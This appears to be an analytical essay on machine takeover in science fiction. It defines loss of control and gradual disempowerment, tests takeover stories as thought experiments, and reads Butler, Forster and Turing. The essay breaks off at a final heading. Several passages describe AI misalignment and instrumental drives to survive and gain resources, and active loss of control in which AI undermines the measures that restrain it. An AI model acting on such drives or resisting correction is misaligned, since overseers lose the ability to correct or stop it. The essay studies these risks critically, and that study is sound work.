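# Machine takeover in science fiction and what it says about risk and human supremacy

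## Machine takeover stories and the terms needed to discuss them

Machine takeover is a science fiction theme in which machines escape human control and then rule, replace or kill people. Writers have explored it since at least 1863, long before anyone built an electronic computer, and it has appeared in magazines, plays, novels and films. The machines include humanoid robots, giant computers and swarms of tiny flying parts. Some hate people, some are devoted to them, and some take no notice of them.

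Comparing the stories requires a few terms with fixed meanings. A *machine takeover* is an outcome in which machines, and no longer people, decide what happens to humanity. *Loss of control* is the point after which people can no longer correct, stop or replace a machine system they depend on or face. A *route* is the series of steps in a story that leads from human control to loss of control.

A takeover requires a loss of control, because people who can still shut a machine down have the final say, however much they have delegated to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about real institutions, arguing that handing decisions to a machine does not disempower people who keep effective decision rights and can still replace it. But people can lose control of a machine without a takeover, as with a weapon that nobody can switch off.

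### Loss of control outside fiction

"Loss of control" is also a term in AI policy, where specialists have not agreed on its meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves that possibility open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert assessment, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three levels. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. A film in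 which the human resistance finally wins would usually depict bounded loss of control.

Specialists also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. In passive loss, people come to rely on the systems so heavily that they gradually lose control, without anyone undermining those measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts both as loss of control. Fiction also includes both, although active loss is better suited to film.

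Control is harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then to attain them reliably. On this view, power over other things is only a means, since a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook. Control therefore comes in degrees, and one group can have it while another has lost it. People can also lose it without any machine gaining it, because disruption is enough to keep them from reaching their goals. These distinctions are useful for reading fiction, where "humanity" often loses control in a single sentence. A general may lose control of the missiles, for example, while a farmer who never had a say in them loses none.

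Experts disagree about how likely any of this is in reality. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some think such scenarios are implausible, while others consider extinction a serious possibility. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates their plausibility as weak but recommends that governments keep monitoring AI for abilities that would make them more plausible.

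### Four outcomes

The stories end, broadly, in one of four conditions: extinction, captivity, domestication under kind rule, or slow irrelevance.

Extinction means that no people are left, and in some stories no other living things either. It is the hardest outcome to bring about because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want a separate explanation of why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, though many novelists leave it out.

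In captivity, people survive, but the machines hold them by force. This is close to what the philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls domination, which is illegitimate power over someone. A good basketball coach has a lot of power over the team and decides who plays where and how everyone trains. But the coach does not disempower the players, because they have agreed to this and it serves their careers.

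Domestication looks more like the coach than the jailer. The machines feed people, keep them safe and perhaps amused, and make the decisions. But unlike a team, which can sack its coach, the people have not consented or have no way to withdraw their consent. Bales has two further terms. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a good life of one's own, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Kind rulers might take away only the influence, or they might take away both and describe this as care. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right, even if humanity survives and prospers.

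In slow irrelevance, nobody rules in the ordinary sense, and nobody seizes power on a particular day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, the money that pays for labour stops flowing mainly to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that drop it. Each change adds to the pressure for the next, without any malice involved.

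Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps richer than before, but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looks prosperous on paper. These cases don't quite fit the definition of loss of control as a point, because there may well be a point after which people cannot recover their position, but nobody living through it could tell when it happened.

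One outcome can also turn into another. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the survivors of a war live pleasantly under machine government, many of them in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them. Meanwhile the machines build an economy that needs no humans, and once it works they exterminate the people who are left. So a story that closes with machines ruling kindly may simply end before that rule changes.

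### Malice, competence and the anthill

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. An AI teacher who kept having "The Terminator Conversation" with classes asked whether it was naive to dismiss the idea of evil machines. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who doesn't hate ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. Hawking repeated the comparison in his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes it.

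The technical word for what Hawking had in mind is *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. It can arise because the makers specified a goal that is a poor stand-in for the one they meant, or because the system learned the wrong thing from its training. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an example of the second kind. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A harmless mismatch of this sort becomes dangerous when combined with *instrumental goals*, which are things worth seeking because they help with almost any other goal, such as staying switched on or getting money. Hawking credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the argument that a very intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and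 acquire resources whatever its final goal was, because both would make it more likely to reach that goal. The "probably" matters, because Sienicki and Sienicki point out that not every capable system must seek power, and Bales guesses that AI will not seek it insatiably.

The anthill comparison is flawed because in most of the stories people build the machines, and so get a chance to choose the machines' goals. The ants did not build the engineer and had no such chance.

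### Two claims of human supremacy

"Human supremacy" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The factual claim is that humans hold more power than any other kind of being on Earth. For example, people control how many tigers there are and where they may live, while tigers have no comparable control over people. Anyone can check this claim by observation, and it could stop being true.

The moral claim is that humans *ought* to hold that power, or that their interests count for more. A researcher makes this claim when she defends testing a new drug on mice before giving it to people by saying that a human life matters more than a mouse's, a value judgment that counting mice or people can't settle.

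A machine takeover would make the factual claim false, but it would not settle the moral one. For this reason, Bales asks whether humans would lose power and mostly sets aside whether that would be bad. He notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is a different case from a democracy losing it. Chin and colleagues cite a related point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that control over oneself is usually good but control over others can be slavery, so it is not obvious that every loss of control is bad. This point applies directly to stories in which the machines start out as servants.

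The moral claim also has two halves, and a person can accept one without the other. Someone might hold that human interests come first and conclude that a wise machine should govern, because it would look after those interests better than any parliament has. Someone else might insist that people should govern themselves even if they do it badly. Stories of kind machine rule force a choice between these positions, whereas stories of massacre never do, because both positions condemn a massacre.

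### From *Frankenstein* to 2025

- 1818: In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein will not give his creature a mate, for fear that "a race of devils" would spread and endanger the human species.
- 1863: Samuel Butler's article "Darwin among the Machines" raises the prospect that machines will evolve and supplant people as the dominant species.
- 1920: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduces the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour.
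- The Cold War: Writers put computers in charge of weapons and whole societies, as D. F. Jones does in the novel *Colossus* (1966).
- The 1980s: The film *The Terminator* (1984) gives the killer robot a mass audience.
- 2025: AI researchers and forecasters publish takeover stories as forecasts about the near future.

Victor's creature is not a machine, and strictly speaking, neither are Čapek's robots. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry describes them as artificial people of organic origin, closer to what later writers called androids. Both works still belong in the history of machine takeover stories because later stories repeat their fear that made beings will multiply and no longer need their makers. Victor is unusually careful in that he acts to prevent such a population before it exists.

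Fear of machines in science fiction has risen and fallen over time. The early pulp magazines had plenty of artificial brains that went mad and turned on their creators, but by the end of the 1930s sympathetic robots were displacing them. The atom bomb revived suspicion of machines after 1945, and it eased again in the late 1950s. Murderous robots returned in force in the 1980s, more in films than in books. Franklin, in *Computers in Fiction*, finds that stories about quieter fears, of depending too much on machines or being replaced by intelligent ones, were already commonplace by the 1930s.

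Not every writer thought a takeover would be bad. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry, Isaac Asimov favoured the idea of a machine-run society from 1950 onwards, and Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976) presents a secret takeover by computers as possibly not a misfortune. Revolts against a more or less benign mechanical ruler became common in the genre, and Asimov's 1975 satire on them questions whether such a revolt is desirable.

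### Which stories, and why

A selection of takeover stories is more useful if it covers different ways that humans lose control to machines. A list of the best-known stories would give too much space to military computers that turn on their owners.

Butler's machines take over by evolving, with help from people who have come to depend on them. In *R.U.R.* and the film *The Matrix* (1999), machine workers revolt. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines take over by obeying an instruction that sounds entirely benevolent. In *Colossus* and *The Terminator*, governments hand their weapons to a computer. The machines in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* and Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories have outlasted their makers and are a danger to anything alive. The forecasts of 2025 begin with companies competing to build ever more capable AI.

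This principle excludes some famous examples. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of a crew, but it takes over only one spaceship and never controls humanity's future. Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) does depict a machine takeover, in which the computer holds the last five people alive prisoner. But that computer grew out of Cold War military systems, and *Colossus* covers the same route with far more attention to how the handover happens.

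## How a story can be tested as a thought experiment

A reader can check whether a takeover story's ending follows from its beginning, even though the story is invented and there are no real events to check it against. Philosophers and physicists do this with *thought experiments*, imagined cases they use to find out what follows from stated assumptions.

Wiltsche's (2019) paper *The Forever War* compares Joe Haldeman's science fiction novel of the same name with one of Einstein's best-known thought experiments. In the thought experiment, a train is moving along a straight track at constant speed when light flashes at both ends. Someone standing beside the track, exactly halfway between the flashes, sees both at the same moment and concludes that they happened together. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and away from the rear one, so she sees the front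 flash first. Because light travels at the same speed for both people, she concludes that the front flash happened first. Both are right, because whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the person measuring them is moving.

Haldeman's novel *The Forever War* needs far more detail than Einstein's thought experiment about a train, which works without explaining where the train is going or why anyone is on it. Haldeman's soldiers travel so fast that a tour of duty lasts months for them and centuries for everyone on Earth, and each time they come home they find the prices, medicine, sexual customs and even the language stranger than before. In Wiltsche's terms, the train gives "physical understanding" of relativity, while the novel is meant to give "existential understanding", roughly a sense of what the theory would mean for somebody's life.

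In *How to Do Philosophy with Sci-Fiction*, Pezzano and Gualeni make a similar distinction between thought experiments and philosophical novels. A thought experiment is short and sparse, keeps to a single theme and often ends with an open question, while a philosophical novel usually has a detailed world, several themes and a conclusion. The conclusion matters most for testing, because the novelist has already decided what happens and the reader has to work out whether it really would happen.

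### The logic of a small case

The following takeover story is short enough to count as a thought experiment. A city lets a computer run its water pumps. The computer has an off switch, and the mayor keeps the key. Over the years the city scraps its hand-operated pumps, and the engineers who knew how to run them retire. One summer the computer starts rationing water in a way the council hates. The mayor takes out the key, remembers that without the computer the city would run out of water within two days, and puts it back.

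The people of this city can no longer correct, stop or replace a machine they depend on, so they have lost control of it, although the switch works perfectly. The philosopher Sören Häggqvist has a general model for arguments of this kind, which Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, sets out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- The case C is possible: ◊C
- If the theory T is true, then W would be true in case C: T ⊃ (C □→ W)
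- In case C, W would be false: C □→ ¬W
- So T is false: ¬T

Here C is the city's situation, T is the theory that people who hold an off switch can always take back control, and W is the statement that the mayor can take back control. The mayor can't, so the theory is false.

The first premise requires only that the case be possible, however unlikely. Such a case can refute a claim that something always happens, but not a claim that it usually happens. An author can cheat on the third premise by making the mayor put the key back, so the reader has to judge whether a real mayor would, or whether tankers from the next town would arrive in time.

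Uckelman accepts this as a model of thought experiments but denies that it fits fiction, and she lists six differences between the two. Thought experiments aim to derive a contradiction, and many refute a general claim, whereas fiction shows how a general fact affects particular people. Thought experiments can also be wildly unbelievable, nobody judges them by their prose, their characters do not develop, and they rarely make anyone cry. So a reader who tests a novel as a thought experiment will ignore much of what makes it a good novel.

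### What the longer form adds

De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, think that philosophers lose something when they cut so much from their thought experiments. On their account, thought experiments and speculative fiction use the same mental abilities: imagining the future and how things might have gone differently. Someone who thinks "if only I had bought a house five years ago" changes one link in a chain of events and follows the consequences. A philosopher or a novelist does the same with a bigger change.

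When people imagine distant events, they tend to concentrate on the essential features and forget the context, so they overestimate how good or bad the events would be. When they think about the near future, they fill in concrete details but invent very little. De Smedt and De Cruz argue that speculative fiction combines the strengths of both ways of thinking, because a novelist has to supply concrete details, such as food prices, even for a far future.

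They also think that fiction helps by absorbing readers and making them feel for the characters. One of their examples is the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which machines called Cylons have exterminated most of humanity. Cylon ships catch up with the surviving fleet every 33 minutes. The human leaders suspect that the Cylons are tracking a passenger liner, so they decide to destroy it with its 1,345 passengers. The pursuit stops, and 47,973 people live. Philosophers usually present this choice in a few sentences about a runaway train that someone can divert so that it kills one person instead of five. Most people say they would divert it. Viewers of the episode also see how such a decision affects the people who make it, for example when the president keeps a paper with the ship's name on her desk.

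The same episode shows what can go wrong. The leaders turn out to be right because the scriptwriter made the pursuit stop. A television network's objection also changed the detail that mattered most to the moral question. In the original script, the pilots saw people inside the liner before they fired, but the broadcast version has only ambiguous movement behind the portholes.

Bare cases have problems too. De Smedt and De Cruz cite work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that professional philosophers' verdicts on versions of the runaway train case depended on the order in which they read them. The evidence that fiction does better is thinner. In one experiment, people who had read fiction minded uncertainty less than people who had read non-fiction. In another, readers who became absorbed in a story grew more empathetic over time, while those who did not became less so. Neither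 result shows that fiction helps people judge consequences more accurately. De Smedt and De Cruz also interviewed philosophers who write science fiction or fantasy. All agreed that the form has a unique value, but people who choose to write fiction are likely to think so. One of them, Schwitzgebel, cautioned that some moral questions call for emotional engagement and others for setting emotion aside.

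Uckelman argues that constructing a satisfying plot *is* constructing an argument. A reader can ask why any event happened, and in a good story the answer lies in motives and goals the author has already established. An author who introduced the wizard Gandalf only when somebody had to fight the Balrog would be cheating, much like a philosopher who added a new premise on the last page. A villain whose only motive is that he is the villain also fails. The same standard applies to machines. If a computer rations water because its makers told it never to let the reservoir fall below half, the reader can examine that reason, which they can't do if the computer simply turns evil in the second act.

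Uckelman also thinks fiction has an advantage over ordinary philosophy because its starting points need no justification. A philosopher who wants to assume that thinking machines exist has to defend the assumption and then the arguments for it, while a novelist can simply begin with the machines. She argues that stories based on false assumptions still teach us something about what would follow from them. She adds that people remain people in an invented world, so what a writer learns about their reactions also applies to the real one. This second point seems too generous to fiction. Readers learn how one author thinks people would react, and authors can be wrong about this, particularly when nobody has ever been in the situation.

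### Why a good story is a poor forecast

Even a well-argued plot is weak evidence of what is likely. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, gave the name *good-story bias* to the tendency to judge a future likely because it makes a satisfying plot. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, so futures that make good stories feel familiar and therefore realistic. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He recommends raising one's probability estimates for boring futures and lowering them for dramatic ones.

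Bostrom does not conclude that people should worry less. Correcting for the bias might even raise the estimated total probability of disaster, because people have overlooked the dull disasters. Among takeover outcomes, slow irrelevance is the obvious candidate for an overlooked disaster, since it has no battle and no villain. Bostrom presents the bias as a plausible supposition, though. He offers no experiment to measure it, and he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

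The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more broadly to any use of a story as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that more than half the time he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he hears is a mention of the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thinks people treat the films as historical cases, asking "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", even though they don't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date that the *Terminator* films give for nuclear war. Despite their enthusiasm, De Smedt and De Cruz acknowledge a similar problem, that readers pick up invented facts from stories and then believe they knew them all along.

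Careful writing can't solve this, because a storyteller has no way to express uncertainty about what happens. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien spacecraft, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. An honest forecaster has to think in probabilities like these, but a novelist has to choose one object and then settle details as minor as the colour of everybody's earrings.

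Someone who asks whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one scenario without first gathering most of the evidence needed to support it. Yudkowsky measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the range of possibilities. In his example, which uses purely illustrative figures, the capsule scenario requires 100 bits, and 98 of those are needed just to make it worth discussing. Starting from the film also leads people to ask who will win the war instead of how many kinds of mind an AI might have or how much depends on the way it starts out.

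Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a fictional character as evidence. Somebody had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that linking brains to computers might not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that he was arguing about fiction. He allows that an author's choices can hint at what the author finds plausible, but the issue still has to be argued on its merits. The pump story meets this objection because anyone can restate its argument without the city or the mayor. The objection applies more strongly to the takeover scenarios of 2025, because they were presented as forecasts.

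### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

De Smedt and De Cruz value fiction for its detail, but detail also distorts judgements of probability. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Yet Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge a more detailed account to be more probable.

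In April 1982, researchers asked 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half of the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. Their average was 3.1%, although every such flood is also a flood somewhere in North America.

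Professionals made the same error. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts. One group estimated an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47%, more than three times as much, to both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

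Motives have this effect too. In another test, students ranked what the police might conclude about a man under investigation. They ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee higher when the description added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The shorter description covers that motive and every other one, so it must be at least as probable. A scriptwriter who gives a computer a grudge misleads the audience in the same way, because the grudge seems to explain the takeover and so makes it feel more likely.

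### One story and a class of outcomes

A long plot can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. Most readers would accept every step, but the chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%.

People who worry about machine takeover usually have more than one plot in mind. If there are twenty independent routes to a takeover, each with a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one. A critic could therefore be right that each story is unlikely and still be wrong to dismiss the possibility of a takeover.

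A reader who thinks in scenarios may overestimate the probability of one vivid takeover and underestimate the probability of takeover in general. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached by a series of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways.

The 18% total depends on giving each route a 1% chance, and nobody has measured those chances. If each were 0.1%, the total would be about 2%. The routes' independence is also doubtful. Companies rushing to drop human oversight might open several routes at once, and a reliable way of stopping any machine would close several. If a single hidden fact decided all twenty, with a 1% chance each, they would happen or fail together and the total would be 1%.

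In a chain of steps, dependence can work in the opposite direction. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so no more than a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Passing the early stages was evidence that he could pass the later ones. In the same way, a fictional machine that has already fooled its makers is more likely to fool the army later.

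Yudkowsky thinks forecasters in general shouldn't multiply stages like this. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the practice because people estimating something large and uncertain have little else to rely on, and listing the steps makes them think each one through. The method seems sound enough if the forecaster judges each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the ten-step figure of 11% holds only under that condition.

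### What a story can establish

This arithmetic doesn't weaken the argument of the pump story, which doesn't depend on the story being likely. If a designer claims that an off switch is enough to keep people in control, one coherent case in which the switch works and people have lost control anyway refutes the claim, even if the odds of that case are one in a million. A story can therefore show that a safeguard is insufficient without showing that it will probably fail.

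Tversky and Kahneman call it highly misleading to rely mainly on scenarios when judging probabilities, but they accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. Their flood question may be an example. The students who read about the earthquake were given a possible cause that the other students may not have thought of, so part of the error may be that the other students' estimate of 2.2% was too low.

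The case has to be coherent. If the pump story works only because nobody in a large city thinks of asking the neighbours for water, it refutes nothing. A safeguard that can fail may still be worth having, as seat belts are. A designer who takes the story seriously should keep the off switch and also some pumps that people can run by hand.

### The four questions

A reader can put four questions to any takeover story. The answers here are for the story of the pumps.

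1. *What does the story assume?* The city has kept no pumps that people can run by hand.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* It does if the city would run dry before anyone could restore the old pumps, but not if the reservoir holds a year's supply.
3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The mayor's hesitation over the key makes a good scene, but the city had lost control years earlier, when the last engineer retired.
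4. *What survives if the details change?* With electricity in place of water, or a software fault in place of rationing, the switch is still useless as long as the city cannot live without the machine.

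## Samuel Butler's evolving machines

The oldest well-known argument for machine takeover rests on the same kind of dependence as the story of the pumps. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler was a 27-year-old Englishman who farmed sheep in the province and had read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859) with delight. He applied Darwin's theory to machines and concluded that they would replace humans as rulers of the earth. He later expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

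### The argument of the 1863 letter

Butler's argument in *Darwin Among the Machines* has five steps:

1. Machines improve much faster than living things. Butler compares the lever, the simplest machine, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. Animals and plants progress slowly by comparison.
2. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. People copy the machines that serve them well and stop making the others.
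3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which will do for machines what intellect has done for humans.
4. More people every day spend their lives tending machines or developing them.
5. In the end machines will hold "the real supremacy over the world", and a human will be to a machine what a horse or a dog is to a human.

The second step would come easily to a sheep farmer, who changes his flock by choosing which animals breed. Butler even finds a vestigial organ, like the human appendix, in a machine. He explains that the small bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe was once a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table. He says these leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because people select faster than nature does.

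Butler's argument doesn't require machines to want power, or anything else. But if people keep only the machines that serve them, the machines should become better servants, just as breeding has produced obedient dogs. In the letter, Butler gives little reason why they would become masters instead, beyond the growing number of people who look after them. A stoker who shovels coal into a ship's boiler all day may feel like its slave, but the shipowner who pays him can have the boiler scrapped.

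Butler thinks people will probably be better off under the machines' rule than in their present "wild state", because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He says people treat their horses and cattle well for similar reasons, and adds, deadpan, that farm animals are happier on the whole because people eat meat.

This reassurance depends on machines continuing to need people, and Butler contradicts himself about that. He first writes that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands. A few sentences later he allows that machines may eventually reproduce by themselves, since people would like nothing better and already use machines to make machines. If people brought this about, the machines would no longer have any reason to keep them.

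### The call for war

After promising his readers a comfortable servitude, Butler abruptly calls for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. If anyone objects that destroying them all is impossible, he argues, the objection proves that "the mischief is already done" and that people are already slaves who have accepted their slavery.

A reader can avoid Butler's conclusion by replying that the war is possible but foolish. Being unable to give up machines altogether is also different from being unable to control them. A town cannot live without wells, but its people can close a contaminated well and dig another. In 1863 people could likewise scrap any particular engine or replace it with a better one. Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way to restore it.

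Butler's challenge works better against a single system, such as the computer in the story of the pumps, which the city could neither do without nor replace.

### The Book of the Machines

The narrator of Butler's novel *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range and finds a country that has banned most machinery. About five hundred years earlier, a scholar had written a treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their machines. The narrator translates the treatise as "The Book of the Machines".

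The scholar begins by arguing that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have called it impossible for conscious creatures to arise there, and yet they did. He then points to a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots towards the light as if it knew what it wanted. If this counts as a low form of consciousness, he argues, a steam engine may have the beginnings of consciousness too. If it does not, then humans are descended from things with no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. This shows at most that nobody can rule out conscious machines, and gives no reason to expect them.

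He next takes up the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce either unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. He adds that it doesn't matter that no steam engine ever built another, because most ants and bees never breed, and a few kinds of machine could likewise do the breeding for all the rest. The comparison is ingenious, but people could decide together to stop building engines, and bees cannot make that kind of decision about clover.

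The scholar fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any machine that exists now. He compares what machines have achieved in the last thousand years with the twenty million years for which, he supposes, conscious beings have existed. He wants to destroy the most advanced machines while they are still harmless, because a rebellion against them will cause more suffering the longer people put it off. Fast progress in the past doesn't guarantee fast progress later, but the point about delay holds even if progress slows, provided that people keep becoming more dependent on machines. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, and taking it away suddenly would be like doubling the population without any extra food. He estimates that humanity would be extinct in six weeks without any machines or any knowledge of how to make them.

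Even so, the shipowner is free to scrap his boiler. The scholar approaches this problem when he discusses an engine driver, who can stop the train whenever he pleases but chooses to stop only where his employers want him to, because they provide his food and warmth. This raises the question of whether the people who "drive the driver" have any freedom, but the narrator calls the scholar's answer obscure and says he has left it out.

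A better answer appears elsewhere in the treatise. Animals improve because they compete with one another. Machines cannot do this by themselves, so people compete on their behalf, and anyone who fails to adopt better machines falls behind and may be ruined. If the shipowner scraps his boiler, he will lose his cargo to other people's steamships. No owner can afford to give up his machines alone. This argument fills the gap in the 1863 letter without any comparison to potatoes or bees.

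### Machines as limbs

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the scholar. He argues that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. He calls humans "machinate" mammals, whose bodies now evolve through inventions.

Butler had published this reply himself seven years before the novel, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which appeared in *The Press* on 29 July 1865. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of his New Zealand journalism, reprints it. In it he corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as living creatures that will triumph over mankind.

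If machines are limbs, there is no rival species to fear, and the important question is who owns the limbs. Butler observes that a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and go to England whenever he likes, while a poor man, who has only his legs, cannot, so rich and poor differ more in their bodies than the so-called races do. But the theory does not make people any less dependent on machines, since people cannot easily give up their limbs.

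The Erewhonians side with the scholar and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on this cutoff after years of arguing over the mangle, a device for pressing laundry, which they finally judge dangerous. A civil war follows and is said to kill half the population. The opponents of machinery win with new weapons they invent during the fighting, so even they need better machines to compete. The ban lasts for centuries, and by the time the narrator arrives, scholars study the broken machines in museums as harmless antiquities. Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels include a similar revolt, the Butlerian Jihad, whose name, according to Sci Phi Journal, alludes to Butler.

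### How far Butler was joking

Some of the novel's first reviewers thought that Butler was ridiculing Darwin by stretching his theory to absurdity. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, and professed "the most profound admiration" for the theory. The denial is believable. In 1865 he had written to Darwin about how much the *Origin* fascinated him. Before that, he had published an anonymous dialogue in *The Press* explaining the theory, which impressed Darwin so much that he tried to get an English magazine to reprint it. Butler became one of Darwin's fiercest critics only later.

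The same preface suggests that Butler was mocking a way of arguing. He calls the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hints that they would naturally apply to a book he refuses to name. The narrator thinks the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery" because they let a clever philosopher talk them out of their common sense. The scholar's reason for resisting the machines is also a joke at his expense. Darwin's readers had just learned that their remotest ancestors were not human, and the scholar says he would lose all self-respect if he learned the same about his own.

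Butler seems to have taken the theory of extra limbs more seriously. In the preface to the 1901 edition, he writes that it eventually led him to the account of heredity in his book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed. So he probably did not expect machines to rule the world. That does not refute the argument, but it is a good reason to distrust the parts that depend on analogy and give more weight to competition and dependence, which anyone can observe directly.

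### Forster's Machine and Turing's prediction

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines total dependence on a machine. People live underground, alone in small rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. They have forgotten how to live in any other way, and nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it starts to go wrong, they complain about the music and then get used to the faults. The apparatus that repairs the Machine also breaks down, and nobody knows how to fix it. Finally the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die. The Machine never rebels or gains anything from their helplessness, so the story shows a loss of control without a takeover.

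In a 1951 radio talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", the computing pioneer Alan Turing used *Erewhon* to describe a real possibility. He said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*).

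Turing's machines take control because they are cleverer than people, while Butler's could do so without being clever. Turing is closer to Butler on how machines improve. His 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which lists "The Book of the Machines" among its references, proposes building a simple "child machine" and then educating it. The experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection, and Turing hopes this will be faster, as Butler had suggested in his footnote about the pipe.

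It is also hard to tell how serious Turing was. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, and assured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Gonçalves reads this as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at people who believed in human superiority because they valued their own brains highly. On this reading, Turing meant what he said about the machines even though he was teasing the intellectuals.

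### Gradual disempowerment

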